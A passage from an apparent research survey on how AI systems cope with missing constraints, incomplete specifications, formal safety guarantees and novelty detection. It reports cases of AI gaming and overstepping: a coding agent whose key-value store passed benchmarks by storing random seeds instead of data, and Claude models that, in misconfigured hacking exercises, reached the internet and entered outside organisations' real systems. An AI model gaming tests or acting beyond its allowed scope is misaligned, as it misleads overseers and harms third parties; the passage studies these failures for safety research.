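An agent notices a missing goal because it cannot proceed sensibly without one, but nothing prompts it to ask about a missing constraint, because it can finish the task without it. The agent can apply the decision rule only to its own estimate of its doubt. Suppose it is about to open a forbidden file, and the harm would be 1,000. If it has no hint of the ban and puts its doubt at 0.001%, the left side of the rule is 0.00001 × 1,001, or about 0.01. That is less than the penalty for asking, 0.1, so the agent opens the file. It has applied the rule correctly to an estimate that was wrong.

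Conformal prediction has the same weakness, because a robot with only one option on its list does not ask whether that option is allowed. Inverse reward design does better if the forbidden thing is new to the system, as lava was, but it may not protect a file of credentials that looks like any other file.

However, ignorance does not fully explain why agents rarely asked. In the scheduling task with ambiguous constraints, the instruction still banned secret material and told the agent to decide whether it needed the profile. Agents had a reason to ask in such cases, but they asked in only 5.8% of runs across all the tasks with ambiguous constraints. As in UnderSpecBench, signs of danger did not reliably lead agents to ask.

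An agent could ask a general question before it starts, such as whether there is anything it must not open or change. If one task in 20 has a hidden limit and the penalty for breaking it is 10, a perfect answer would be worth about 0.05 × 11 = 0.55, more than the 0.1 penalty for asking. But a user who forgot to mention a limit may forget it again. A specific question, such as "May I open the file with the login credentials?", is more likely to remind them, but the agent must first recognise that credentials are often off limits. Huang and colleagues advise users to state constraints before anything else.

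### Training agents to ask

Language models learn mainly to answer questions, and *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) observes that their training gives them little guidance on when to ask one. Prompting a model to ask when unsure does not solve the problem. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

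The CIGAsk training method rewards asking useful questions separately from knowing when to ask. It scores a question by how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed reference model gives to the correct answer. If the reply raises it from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If the question is vague and the reply raises it only to 0.25, the gain is about 0.22. A separate reward or penalty at the end depends on whether the request was ambiguous, so the model also learns when not to ask.

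Training a system to ask or hold back when unsure requires examples labelled with the right answer and whether the request is ambiguous. Developers can easily make such examples by deleting a detail from a clear request, but the model may then learn to notice only the kinds of detail they thought to delete. A model trained on requests with missing dates and file names could still overlook a missing constraint.

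*Asking What Matters* (2026) focuses on software engineering. It examines which missing facts affect whether an agent completes a task and which questions users can answer, then trains a model on both. A user may know what a program should do but not which internal function should do it, so asking about the function wastes time even if the answer would be useful. In the experiments, the agent asks a simulated user questions before it starts work. This minimizes interruptions but misses gaps that appear only later, such as the discovery of five old copies. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent reports its uncertainty, reasoning and next action at every step.

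### The cost of asking too often

The simple decision rule treats each question separately, but people's attention is limited. If they approve requests by habit, as many users of coding agents seem to, each additional question can make the other answers less reliable.

Suppose an agent faces 100 decisions in a day, with b = 1, H = 10 and c = 0.1. It has 20% doubt about ten of them and 2% doubt about the other 90. Under the simple rule, it should ask about all 100, because even at 2% doubt, 0.02 × 11 = 0.22, which is more than c. With perfect answers, this would gain 31.8 points over guessing every time.

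Now suppose the user answers correctly 99% of the time when there are ten questions, but only 90% of the time when there are 100. If the agent asks only about the ten most doubtful decisions, each question gains (0.99 − 0.80) × 11 − 0.1 = 1.99 points, or 19.9 in total. If it asks about all 100, those ten gain only 1 point each, and each of the other 90 loses 0.98 because the tired user is now wrong more often than the agent would have been. The net loss is 78.2 points, which is worse than asking nothing.

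## Can the intended behaviour and the environment be written down?

An agent would need to ask its user fewer questions if someone had written down everything that mattered in advance. Proofs and monitors depend even more on such a description, because they check a system against stated rules and assumptions. Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify that the description is complete for a system in an open and changing world. Supporters of formal guarantees reply that it often doesn't have to be complete.

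### The store that kept no values

The key-value store that passed its tests without storing its values came from an experiment described in *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026). The paper's system, Jitskit, uses language-model agents to design, write and repeatedly test a database for one particular use. Throughput on a standard benchmark did not improve for about 12 rounds, then suddenly rose about sixfold. A reviewer, surprised by the gain, read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that should have read stored values. The store kept only a 16-byte seed, the generator's starting number, for each key and recomputed the value on request.

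One of the project's sample specifications shows why storing seeds was so much faster. It calls for 250 million values of 100 bytes each and allows 8 gigabytes of memory. The values would fill 25 gigabytes and spill onto a slower disk, whereas the seeds need only 4 gigabytes and fit in memory. To close the loophole, Liu and colleagues recommend test values with hidden randomness and tests that restart the store or run it with too little memory.

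Other omissions were just as ordinary. One specification set a memory budget of 8 gigabytes but didn't include an instruction to leave some free for the store to operate. The agent produced a store that used all of it while idle and crashed within 30 seconds when tested. In another case, the agent used each key directly as a position in a list. This worked because the keys in the test data were densely packed whole numbers, but the store would have returned wrong data with text keys. Liu and colleagues point out that the same code would be a legitimate optimisation if the owner's real keys were also dense whole numbers and this was stated in the specification.

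Jitskit now uses another language-model agent as an auditor, which periodically looks for such tricks and adds tests against them. The finished stores passed these tests too, and they beat the best existing system on all 18 specifications. Repeated revision can therefore produce a specification good enough to be useful. But the reviewer caught the original trick because a sixfold gain looked suspicious, and a trick that gained 10% might have gone unnoticed.

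### Why nobody can certify the description

To certify a set of requirements, someone would have to show that it permits exactly the behaviour that the responsible people would accept. Krentsel and colleagues see several obstacles to doing this by collecting a judgement on every possible case. People often recognise bad behaviour more easily than they can state the rule against it. They also revise their wishes when they see results. For example, a company may not realise that it wants a person to approve large refunds until an agent has paid out a four-figure one. Listing every case would also require a complete description of the world in which the cases arise.

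A model that predicts people's judgements would not solve the problem. Many such models could match every past judgement and still make different predictions about new cases, just as the cone rule and the arrow-truck rule fit the same recordings.

The environment is also hard to describe completely. Reasoning from a description can't show that it includes everything important, and adding detail doesn't solve this problem. Real-world trials help, but engineers can't safely stage every outage or break-in, and some conditions don't exist yet. For example, a program may run correctly for months, then fail when a driver update reduces the memory available to it.

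Even a simple assumption about the environment can be false. Krentsel and colleagues cite a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude models worked on hacking exercises. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access. In three runs, a misconfigured test environment let a model reach the internet, where it entered the real systems of outside organisations and treated them as part of the exercise.

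### The qualification problem and the rising moon

Krentsel and colleagues trace this argument partly to the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who in 1977 discussed what he called the qualification problem, the difficulty of stating every condition under which an action has its intended result. For example, the rule that turning the key starts a car holds only if the tank has fuel, the battery has charge and nothing blocks the exhaust. However many conditions are added to the rule, someone can always think of another.

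*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) applied a similar idea to program verification. On October 5, 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The people assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader Khrushchev was in New York.

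Smith argued that a proof of the software would probably not have exposed the fault. Engineers write both the program and its specification in terms of a model of the world, and in this case the model left out the moon. The proof would have shown only that two formal descriptions agreed. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this agreement "relative consistency" instead of correctness. He made the same objection to simulations, which also run inside a model.

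His example of a refrigerator shows how much people leave unsaid. A buyer's contract might specify a temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, a power limit, a price and a volume. It would still permit a refrigerator that flings projectiles when someone opens the door, and it would count a working refrigerator as faulty if its owner put a running toaster inside. People settle such cases by common sense, but a proof can use common sense only if someone has formalised it.

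Nancy Leveson, a software safety expert quoted by the blogger egdaylight, holds that nearly all accidents involving software result from unsafe requirements. The Uber crash fits this pattern because the design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. But Smith thought some subjects were easier to model than others. He considered warehouse inventories and the flight paths of arriving aircraft fairly regular compared with negotiation or anything else that depends on what people intend.

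### Descriptions that err on the safe side

A perfect match is more than safety requires. Let A be the behaviours that people accept and R those that the requirements permit. Let W be the conditions that can occur in the real world and M those that the model allows for. Closing both gaps would mean R = A and M = W, but a proof of safety needs only

R ⊆ A and W ⊆ M

where ⊆ means "is contained in". The requirements may forbid many harmless actions, and the model may include dangers that never arise. For example, engineers do not have to predict the temperature of a machine if they can rely on it staying below 50 degrees. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal to combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, relies heavily on such over-approximations.

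Nobody can prove W ⊆ M for the real world either, for the reasons Krentsel and colleagues give. But evidence for a generous limit is much easier to gather than evidence for an exact description. The drawback is that the system may refuse to do things that would have been safe.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, also propose to include doubt about the model in the calculation. A verifier can check a plan against a whole set of models, or weight them by how probable they are. In their simplest example, the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. A plan proved safe for n steps is then safe in the real world with a probability of at least

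(1 − ε)^n

If ε, the chance of a mismatch between model and world at each step, is one in a thousand, a proof that covers 1,000 steps guarantees safety with a probability of only about 37%. A controller that acts ten times a second takes those steps in 100 seconds. If ε is one in a million, the probability is 99.9%. But by the rule of three, showing that ε is that low takes about 3 million steps without a mismatch, or 83 hours of operation in representative conditions. The value of the proof therefore depends on test evidence about the model.

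Using a set of models also gives no protection against an omission they all share. The designers of the early-warning station could have considered a hundred models with different missiles and different amounts of radar noise, and left the moon out of every one. For this reason, Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, objects that proving safety in an open world would require a perfect measure of one's own ignorance.

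The most practical reply is to prove more limited claims. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest machines that nobody can log into without the right credentials, AI hardware that works only in a permitted area, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. These rules are short, and people are unlikely to change their minds about them. Engineers already write such specifications routinely when they design automatic controllers.

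### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is the most detailed published criticism of the programme. Dickson points to the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used formal verification to show that the software was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

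The dispute is partly about what the supporters promised. Dickson thinks most of them promised a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that a specification can instead set an upper limit on the probability of harm. Dickson agrees that probability estimates are more realistic but considers them much less valuable, since even a 1% chance of producing a dangerous pathogen is hardly reassuring.

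They also disagree about how much of the world a model must contain. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect a person would require simulating the whole body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes checking only whether any of the virus's proteins could let it into a human cell. This check would err on the side of caution, rejecting some useful gene therapies as well. But it covers only one route to harm, and the paper concedes that the wider defence system it would belong to is beyond current capabilities. A machine that refuses a fixed list of pathogens is far more feasible, but it offers no protection against unlisted ones.

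In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, who has proposed provably safe systems with Max Tegmark, argues that engineers should design systems so that they can be verified. A commenter replies by distinguishing what a program does from what it causes elsewhere. Developers can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but not that its harmless-looking requests will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. To prove that, they would first have to describe every such server and everything that might go wrong in it. Omohundro mainly wants to protect infrastructure from attack. Designing for verification could do that for systems the engineers control, but it doesn't help with somebody else's server.

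Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who built a widely used software-testing tool, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody must still show that the model matches reality. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every approach to safety depends on assumptions, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Both points are sound, as the radar example shows. Writing down "the radar will detect only aircraft and missiles" would not have made it true, but somebody could have objected that the radar would also detect the moon.

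The supporters also accept limits. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes the approach as a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular people do, and recommends it for well-understood systems such as electricity grids. The remaining disagreement is largely about how wide a range of systems it suits. One critic, commenting on the response, calls it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible, and adds that runtime monitoring would be pointless if people believed they had a guarantee. The second objection is weak because the guarantee depends on assumptions about the world, so it makes sense to monitor them.

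### Specifications written by AI

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but thought its help with the harder work of modelling and specification would come too late. The prediction about proofs has held up well. Omohundro cited forecasts that AI would prove theorems as well as a person with a doctorate by 2026, and it now does. But an AI system that is good at proofs may still specify the wrong thing to prove.

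A simple example from Smith shows the difficulty. Suppose someone wants a program that splits a number C into two factors, and the specification asks for A and B such that

A × B = C

Suppose a program's owner wants it to take an integer and return two integers, A and B, whose product is that number. Given 14, the program may return 1 and 14. The owner adds that neither A nor B may be 1, and the program returns −1 and −14. If the owner now requires both to be greater than 1, the program returns 2 and 7, but no answer exists for 13. Each version of the specification is a reasonable translation of the request, and someone could prove that a program satisfies the first two without discovering that those specifications were wrong.

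AI can help by looking for cases where possible specifications disagree, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. A model could show the owner −1 and −14 and ask whether that answer is acceptable. The owner could reply in a few seconds without reading any formulas. But this works only if at least one specification the model proposes includes the condition that rules out the unwanted answer. Comparing independently generated translations of informal mathematics, a check that Krentsel and colleagues mention, has the same limit. It catches random slips, but not a misreading that all the translations share.

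Recent results suggest that models' translations are already useful but need review. In the MENTOR experiments, agents did better with a shield based on a language model's translation of ordinary manuals. That result measures the agents' performance and doesn't show what share of the rules the model translated correctly. Even a faithful translation can be unhelpful if the original rule is poor, such as the ban on writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn.

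In one analysis of failed attempts by the robot programs that Li and colleagues reviewed, about a quarter involved a formal check that required something the instruction did not mention or that contradicted it. The proportion among all attempts may be much lower, since the analysis covered only failures. But such mismatches may be more common in everyday use, because most users have less time than benchmark designers to get their instructions right.

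### Which properties are good candidates for proof

These arguments suggest that a property is a good candidate for proof if people can define a breach in terms of things the system measures or controls, and are unlikely to change that definition when they see new cases. Engineers must also be able to put generous limits on the environment without making the system useless, and the system needs a safe action to take when one of those limits fails.

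**A drone's flight boundary** meets all these conditions fairly well. Suppose a drone flies at up to 15 m/s, knows its position to within 3 metres and takes 0.2 seconds to react. Suppose also that it can brake at 4 m/s² or more in the strongest wind in which it may fly. To be sure of staying inside the boundary, it must begin to stop at a distance of

3 + 15 × 0.2 + 15²/(2 × 4) ≈ 34 metres

In a square field 200 metres wide, a 35-metre margin would leave only 42% of the area for flight at full speed. If the drone slows to 5 m/s near the edge, the margin shrinks to about 7 metres and most of the field becomes usable. The proof still depends on the position error, which interference with satellite signals could increase. The drone should therefore compare its position with other sensors and land if they disagree. The proof also doesn't cover harm to a person standing inside the boundary.

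**A driverless car's duty to avoid active roadworks** is only partly suitable for formal proof. Engineers could try to prove that the car's planner never chooses a lane that the car has marked as closed, except to avoid a collision or obey a police officer. Dalrymple and colleagues call such a ranked set of rules a "rulebook". Waymo gave two explanations for its cars' behaviour in the spring: they gave other hazards too much priority, and they failed to recognise the construction zone. The proof would address only the first, because nobody has a formal definition of everything that roadworks can look like.

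Making the model more cautious does not easily fill that gap. If the car treated every cone as a closure, it would brake for cones stacked beside the road, and an unnecessary stop on a freeway can cause a crash. The car's ability to recognise roadworks therefore needs to be tested on many real closures, and the car also needs up-to-date information about planned ones. The proof can then cover what the car does once it has information about a closure.

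**An agent's duty not to harm its user's interests** is hard to write down in full. Users cannot list all their interests, the list changes, and many effects of the agent's actions depend on how other people react. In another comment on the response to critiques, a critic asks how anyone could build an over-approximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit that psychology.

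It may be unclear which choice is cautious. An agent that keeps every file protects a user who deletes something by mistake but harms one who wanted private records erased. Krentsel and colleagues give the related example of a storage agent that must know whether deleted files should stay deleted after someone restores a backup. Only the user, or someone authorised to decide for them, can settle that.

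Developers can still prove that an agent follows narrower rules, such as a limit on total spending or a ban on changes outside one folder. They have to choose these rules carefully, because a capable agent may satisfy the wording and defeat the purpose. If the rule forbids only the delete command, an agent that needs disk space can overwrite a file with an empty one. Requiring the old contents to remain recoverable would cover both actions and also protect the user from an agent that had merely misunderstood.

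## Can an unfamiliar situation be recognised in time?

If developers cannot foresee every situation, a system needs a way to detect when it has entered one they missed. Monitors rely on this detection to raise an alarm, and systems designed to hold back when unsure rely on it to trigger that response. A car can measure rain or fog directly, but no instrument shows that the object ahead belongs to a category missing from the training data. Engineers instead have the system calculate a novelty score, usually from the network itself, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

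### How detectors score novelty

The simplest score uses the classifier's confidence. A classifier gives each category a number s, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

p₁ = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

If three categories receive scores of 4, 1 and 0, the first has a probability of 94%. If they receive 1, 1 and 0, the highest probability is 42%, so a detector with a threshold of 50% would raise an alarm.

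Other detectors measure how far an image is from familiar categories. A network represents an image as a list of numbers, called features, just before its last step. The features of images in the same category usually form a cluster, and an image far from every cluster counts as novel. A common version, the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for the cluster's shape, so an offset of 3 in a direction where the category typically varies by 1 counts as much as an offset of 30 where it varies by 10.

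Density detectors use a separate model to estimate how probable each input is among familiar data, and flag improbable inputs. Researchers compare detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen novel input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

### High confidence far from the training data

A network's confidence can rise as an input moves away from its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for classifiers built from ReLU functions in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Such a network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the category scores change along straight lines. Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers eventually moves it into a region that it never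 leaves. There, the gap between the top score and the others grows without limit, unless two of the lines have the same slope.

For example, if two categories have the scores 2x and x, the confidence in the first is 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which rises from 73% at x = 1 to 99.995% at x = 10. Dividing all the scores by a constant is a standard way to correct overconfidence, but the confidence still approaches 100% as x grows, only more slowly.

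The theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, because a pixel has a maximum brightness. It also doesn't cover every kind of network. Hein and colleagues showed that networks that score an input by its closeness to stored examples give all categories nearly equal probability when the input is far from the training data. They proposed training ReLU networks to have low confidence on random noise images. This reduced confidence on noise and on some unrelated sets of photographs. On a road, however, an unfamiliar object usually appears in an otherwise ordinary scene, which looks nothing like noise.

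### Uncertainty is not the same as novelty

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that refining these scores will not solve the problem, because a classifier learns only what separates its own categories and may ignore whatever would reveal a new one. They trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The network had not needed to learn how dogs differ from cats, and its features for the two almost entirely overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar categories with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

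Another weakness of confidence is that a classifier can have good reason to be unsure about a familiar image. Many ordinary photographs contain several objects that could each supply the label. Detectors based on confidence distinguished such photographs from photographs of new categories with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Novel images are also often accepted as familiar. When Li and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, more than 60% of novel images also passed, on average across 14 models.

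Some methods train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign of novelty. But the networks agree more as they are trained on more data of a familiar kind, even though new objects are as likely to appear as before. In one experiment, a related method became worse at detecting novelty as the training set grew.

Density is also not enough to identify novel inputs reliably, because it takes no account of what those inputs are like. Suppose familiar readings from a sensor follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and novel readings follow a curve of the same width centred on 2. Readings of −2 and 2 are equally improbable among familiar data, so a density detector treats them alike. But a reading of 2 is about seven times as probable under the novel curve as under the familiar one, while a reading of −2 is about 400 times less probable. A detector can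 use this difference only if it includes some estimate of where novel readings lie.

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found further evidence that detectors often fail because they lack information about the novel data. In one case, the novel inputs were newsgroup posts about Mac hardware. Every detector fitted only to familiar posts performed close to chance, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.60. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples of both familiar and novel posts reached 0.88 using the same network's signals. Those signals did contain information about the difference, but the familiar posts alone were not enough to identify which signals were relevant.

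The study also shows how a faulty test can mislead. A detector for scanned documents scored 0.326, well below guessing, because the network had already trained on memos, the supposedly new category. Once Balachandran removed memos from the training data, the score rose to 0.911. So detectors can work well on some new categories, but it is hard to know beforehand which ones. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that the best scoring method depends on the network's features and on how far the new images differ from the old. They could predict a shortlist of good methods from the features alone. In a test on a different type of network, using the shortlist reduced the shortfall from the best available method by 55 to 80%, compared with always using the strongest single method.

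### When detection is possible in theory

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that in several settings no method can reliably detect novel inputs, however many familiar examples it learns from. They also gave conditions under which detection is possible. One obstacle is overlap, where the same input could be either familiar or novel. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that ruling out overlap does not guarantee success. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and the examples alone do not show which gaps contain familiar inputs and which contain novel ones.

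Detection becomes possible if a known minimum distance separates familiar inputs from novel ones. If that distance is 0.1, anything within 0.1 of a training example must be familiar, and the detector can flag everything else. It never misses a novel input, and its false alarms become rarer as examples fill the familiar region. Garov and Chaudhuri prove a similar result when the two kinds of input do not overlap and the probability of each changes smoothly across the input space.

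The number of examples needed may still be impractical. If each example accounts for a circle of radius 0.1, a detector needs at least 32 to cover a square with sides of length 1. Covering a ten-dimensional cube in the same way takes at least 3.9 billion. Real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests, which reduces the number needed, but novel situations often aren't very different from familiar ones. A lane with cones along its edge and a lane with cones across it may differ only in the position of a few cones.

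### Why most alarms can be false

As with the classifier that blocks a coding agent's dangerous actions, even a good novelty detector raises mostly false alarms if novel inputs are rare. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is novel, and a detector catches 95% of novel inputs and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are novel and 99,900 are familiar, so the detector raises 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. The share of alarms that are right is

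95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9%

A car that checked ten images a second would raise a false alarm about every two seconds. For half the alarms to be right, the detector would have to flag no more than about 1 in 1,050 familiar inputs.

AUROC does not reveal this problem, because it stays the same however rare novel inputs are. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) therefore recommends a measure based on precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of novel inputs the detector catches). On a test set with equal numbers of familiar and novel images, 95% of the alarms from the detector above would be right, which would make it look excellent.

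### Predicting failure instead of novelty

Many unfamiliar situations are harmless. A car does not need to stop for an unfamiliar shop sign, but it needs a warning if it is about to overlook a pedestrian on a familiar street. Some researchers therefore train monitors to predict the main system's mistakes.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, did this for YOLOv8, a network that finds objects in images. They labelled each training image by whether YOLOv8 had missed anyone in it. Their monitor, KGFP, compares YOLOv8's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model. It learns to align the two when YOLOv8 finds everyone, and rejects an image when they diverge. They set the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5% on familiar images and then measured the share of people that YOLOv8 found in the images the monitor accepted:

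| Monitor | Familiar photographs | Rain, snow and fog | Average of six unfamiliar sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 66.1% | 29.1% |
| Novelty detector (nearest neighbours) | 65.1% | 68.3% | 32.8% |
| KGFP | 84.5% | 71.4% | 34.2% |

On familiar photographs, KGFP more than halved the share of people missed, while the novelty detector made almost no difference. This supports the case for predicting failure, because people who are small, partly hidden or in odd poses can be easy to miss even in familiar photographs. The monitor only flags an image as unreliable and does not find the people YOLOv8 missed, so the car still needs a safe response.

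The advantage nearly disappeared on the six unfamiliar sets, which included cartoons, sketches and tattoos as well as bad weather. Recall is 85% on both familiar and novel images according to the paper's conclusion, but 34.2% on the novel ones in its detailed results. The novelty detector did better than KGFP on sketches. A monitor that learns from past mistakes apparently also works less well on unfamiliar data. The test was easier than driving in one respect. YOLOv8 missed more than a third of the people even in familiar photographs, so failures were common and false alarms mattered less. Zimmermann and colleagues also say that the time needed to run DINO on every image is a problem for real-time use.

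### More frames, more sensors and larger models

A detector can also wait until it has flagged several images in a row before raising an alarm. If the one in the earlier example waited for three, and its errors were independent, it would catch 86% of novel situations and wrongly flag about 1 in 8,000 familiar ones. About 87% of its alarms would be right. At ten images a second, waiting for the two extra images adds 0.2 seconds, in which a car travelling at 30 m/s covers 6 metres.

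Errors in consecutive images are rarely independent, though. If low sun or a dirty lens causes half of the false alarms and affects all three images, the false-alarm rate stays at about 2.5%, and fewer than 4% of alarms are correct. A different kind of sensor helps more, because glare that blinds a camera does not affect radar. Changes over time can also serve as a warning. Uber's software repeatedly changed its classification of Elaine Herzberg in the seconds before the crash, and a monitor could have flagged that instability.

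According to Li and colleagues, training larger models on more varied data generally improves detection of unfamiliar inputs, but the gains come slowly. They trained a simple classifier on labelled examples of both familiar and novel images, which a real detector would not have. Even with features from their largest model, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult test was below 0.95, where 1 is perfect, and real detectors did worse. Li and colleagues call the classifier's error irreducible, although a more complex classifier might do better with the same features.

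Developers can also collect examples of unfamiliar things and train the network to recognise "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It correctly classified bottles and cans as "anything else", but often failed with hamsters and mice, which are more similar to porcupines. Developers can instead train the network to give low-confidence predictions on a large set of outside images. This improved detection on most tests, but lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points on altered images of familiar categories, which a system should still classify correctly.

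### Setting the threshold by cost

Whether a 1.9% success rate is acceptable depends on how much harm a false alarm does. The detector in the example raises about 53 false alarms for each correct one. If every correct alarm prevents the harm, the detector is worth having when that harm is more than 53 times as bad as a false alarm. A false alarm that slightly reduces speed might meet that condition, but one that causes an emergency stop on a freeway probably would not.

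The same calculation can change which system looks best. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) rescored published results from 2024, in which language models answered short factual questions or declined to. The model o1-preview answered the most questions correctly, 42.7%, but answered 48.1% wrongly. If each wrong answer cancels two right ones, o1-preview drops to fifth of eight, and Claude 3 Sonnet, which declined 75% of the questions, comes first. A system that declined every question would beat all eight. The models are old and had no chance to adapt to the penalty, but the example shows why developers should set the penalty for errors before they compare systems.

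### When the request looks ordinary

Novelty scores are of little use when an agent receives the order "delete the old copy", because both the words and the task are common. A fact about the folder makes the order dangerous. The agent has to recognise that its information is insufficient by comparing what it has with what it needs for the task.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*. They replaced the task description with "xxxx" when agents were partway through household, science and shopping tasks in simulated environments. The agents could still see their earlier actions and the current state, and the instructions allowed them to ask a question. GPT-5.6-Sol nevertheless took an action in 81.3% of its responses in the household environment, 36.7% in science and 94.6% in shopping.

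It acted most readily when the next step seemed obvious. In the household environment, it acted in 99.7% of responses in such situations, for instance when it had just carried an object to a container, but in 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or destination. Some of these actions were probably reasonable guesses, and few would do damage in a simulation. But in real software, the obvious next step may be to finish a half-completed deletion, which could destroy data that someone needs.

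Training may encourage this habit. An agent that learns from recordings of completed tasks can often predict the next action from the previous ones without using the stated goal. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on such recordings and found that their attention to the task description generally fell. The models also became more likely to repeat a recorded action after the researchers changed the task so that the action no longer suited it. One model correctly restated that two phones belonged in the safe and then put a phone in a drawer. A training penalty for ignoring changes in the task raised one model's average success on unfamiliar tasks from 42.5% to 47.6%.

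*ACCORD* (2026) describes two related habits in failed runs. Agents found the right file but assumed what it contained instead of reading it, or used the tools they already knew without checking whether the task required others. In these cases the agent could have looked up the missing fact itself, without asking anyone.

### Noticing a gap and acting on it

A model may detect that information is missing and still answer. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave two open models questions that lacked a necessary fact, and examined the models' written reasoning as well as their answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill identified the gap in 45.3% of cases but declined to answer in only 18.6%. Qwen3-Thinking identified it in 52.9% and declined in 21.1%. When the models identified the gap but did not decline, they generally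 assumed a value and gave a definite answer.

Instructing the models to check for missing information before answering raised the rates of declining to 52.7 and 65.8%. Gu and colleagues then trained them to state whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it was not. After training, DeepSeek declined in 88.5% of cases and Qwen in 72.4%. Both declined almost every time they noticed a gap, but Qwen still missed the gap in 27% of cases. Training also made the models decline some questions they could have answered, and correct answers to complete questions fell from 91.8 to 86.8% for DeepSeek and from 97.5 to 93.4% for Qwen.

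A missing record is sometimes informative. If a list of people with access to a building is complete, anyone missing from it has no access; if it is incomplete, their access is unknown. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) told models which of these two rules applied and tested whether they followed it. On questions where the rule changed the answer, accuracy ranged from 18% to 99% across models. The best models can therefore apply the distinction almost perfectly when told which rule applies, but the instructions an agent receives seldom mention whether its records are complete.

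### Asking about the facts that matter

An agent that knows its information is incomplete must still work out which missing facts could change its decision. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark of 43 planning tasks. In one, an agent schedules rides for two vehicles. According to its records, the first must return by 11:40, but a simulated operator knows that today it must be back by 10:00. The second vehicle also has a new return time, 10:40, but this does not change which plan is best.

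A program calculates how much each hidden fact matters. Suppose the best plan costs 100 if a restriction does not apply but is impossible if it does, while another plan costs 120 and works in both cases. An agent that does not know whether the restriction applies can limit its worst-case loss to 20% by choosing the second plan, so the fact has a value of 0.2. If one plan is best in both cases, the value is 0 and the agent has no reason to ask about the fact.

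When the agents received every fact at the start, 5 to 28% of their plans were impossible to carry out, depending on the model. When they had to ask questions, 58 to 98% of their first plans were impossible. GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest rate, and GLM-5.3 Flash, which asked an average of 0.6 questions per task, had the highest. The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39 to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41% of similar facts that did not, so they chose their questions only slightly better than chance. On most of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

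The benchmark is stricter than many workplaces, because the operator does not answer general questions such as "Any other constraints?". But real people are not always more forthcoming. When Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator, 43% of their replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from a standard simulated user. Tests with such simulated users can therefore overstate how well an agent recovers.

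An agent with access to a solver could make some of these calculations itself. Before asking about the second vehicle, it could solve the problem again with an earlier return time and skip the question if the same plan remained best. This check covers only the facts the agent chooses to vary. In the same scheduling task, no passenger may ride for more than 25 minutes. That rule affects the best plan but is missing from the agent's records.

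## How much evidence should be required, and who should judge it?

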